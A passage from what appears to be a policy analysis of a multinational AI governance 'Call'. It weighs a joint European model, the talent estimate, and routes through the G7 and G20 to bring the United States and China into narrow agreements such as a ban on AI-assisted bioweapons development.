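The *Blueprint* also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, because it includes people who left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. A joint model would give the signatories a fallback if the United States cut off access, which would make a European ban more credible. But it would not put American or Chinese models under anyone's control, and an open-source frontier model would be especially hard to withdraw if it turned out to be dangerous.

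#### Bringing the others in

The signatories could also use the Call to bring the absent countries into a broader agreement. Støre hoped for a G7 agreement, which would include the United States, Britain and Japan. All six absent countries belong to the G20, as do six of the Call's 24 countries and the EU, so Burnham's G20 presidency is the more promising opportunity. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help middle powers work together.

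The G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block a text or water it down. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Rules on testing or verification would be much harder to agree on. On 4 December Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles to Burnham's plan. Britain was due to take over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit, and its AI Security Institute had promised to publish proposed international standards before then.
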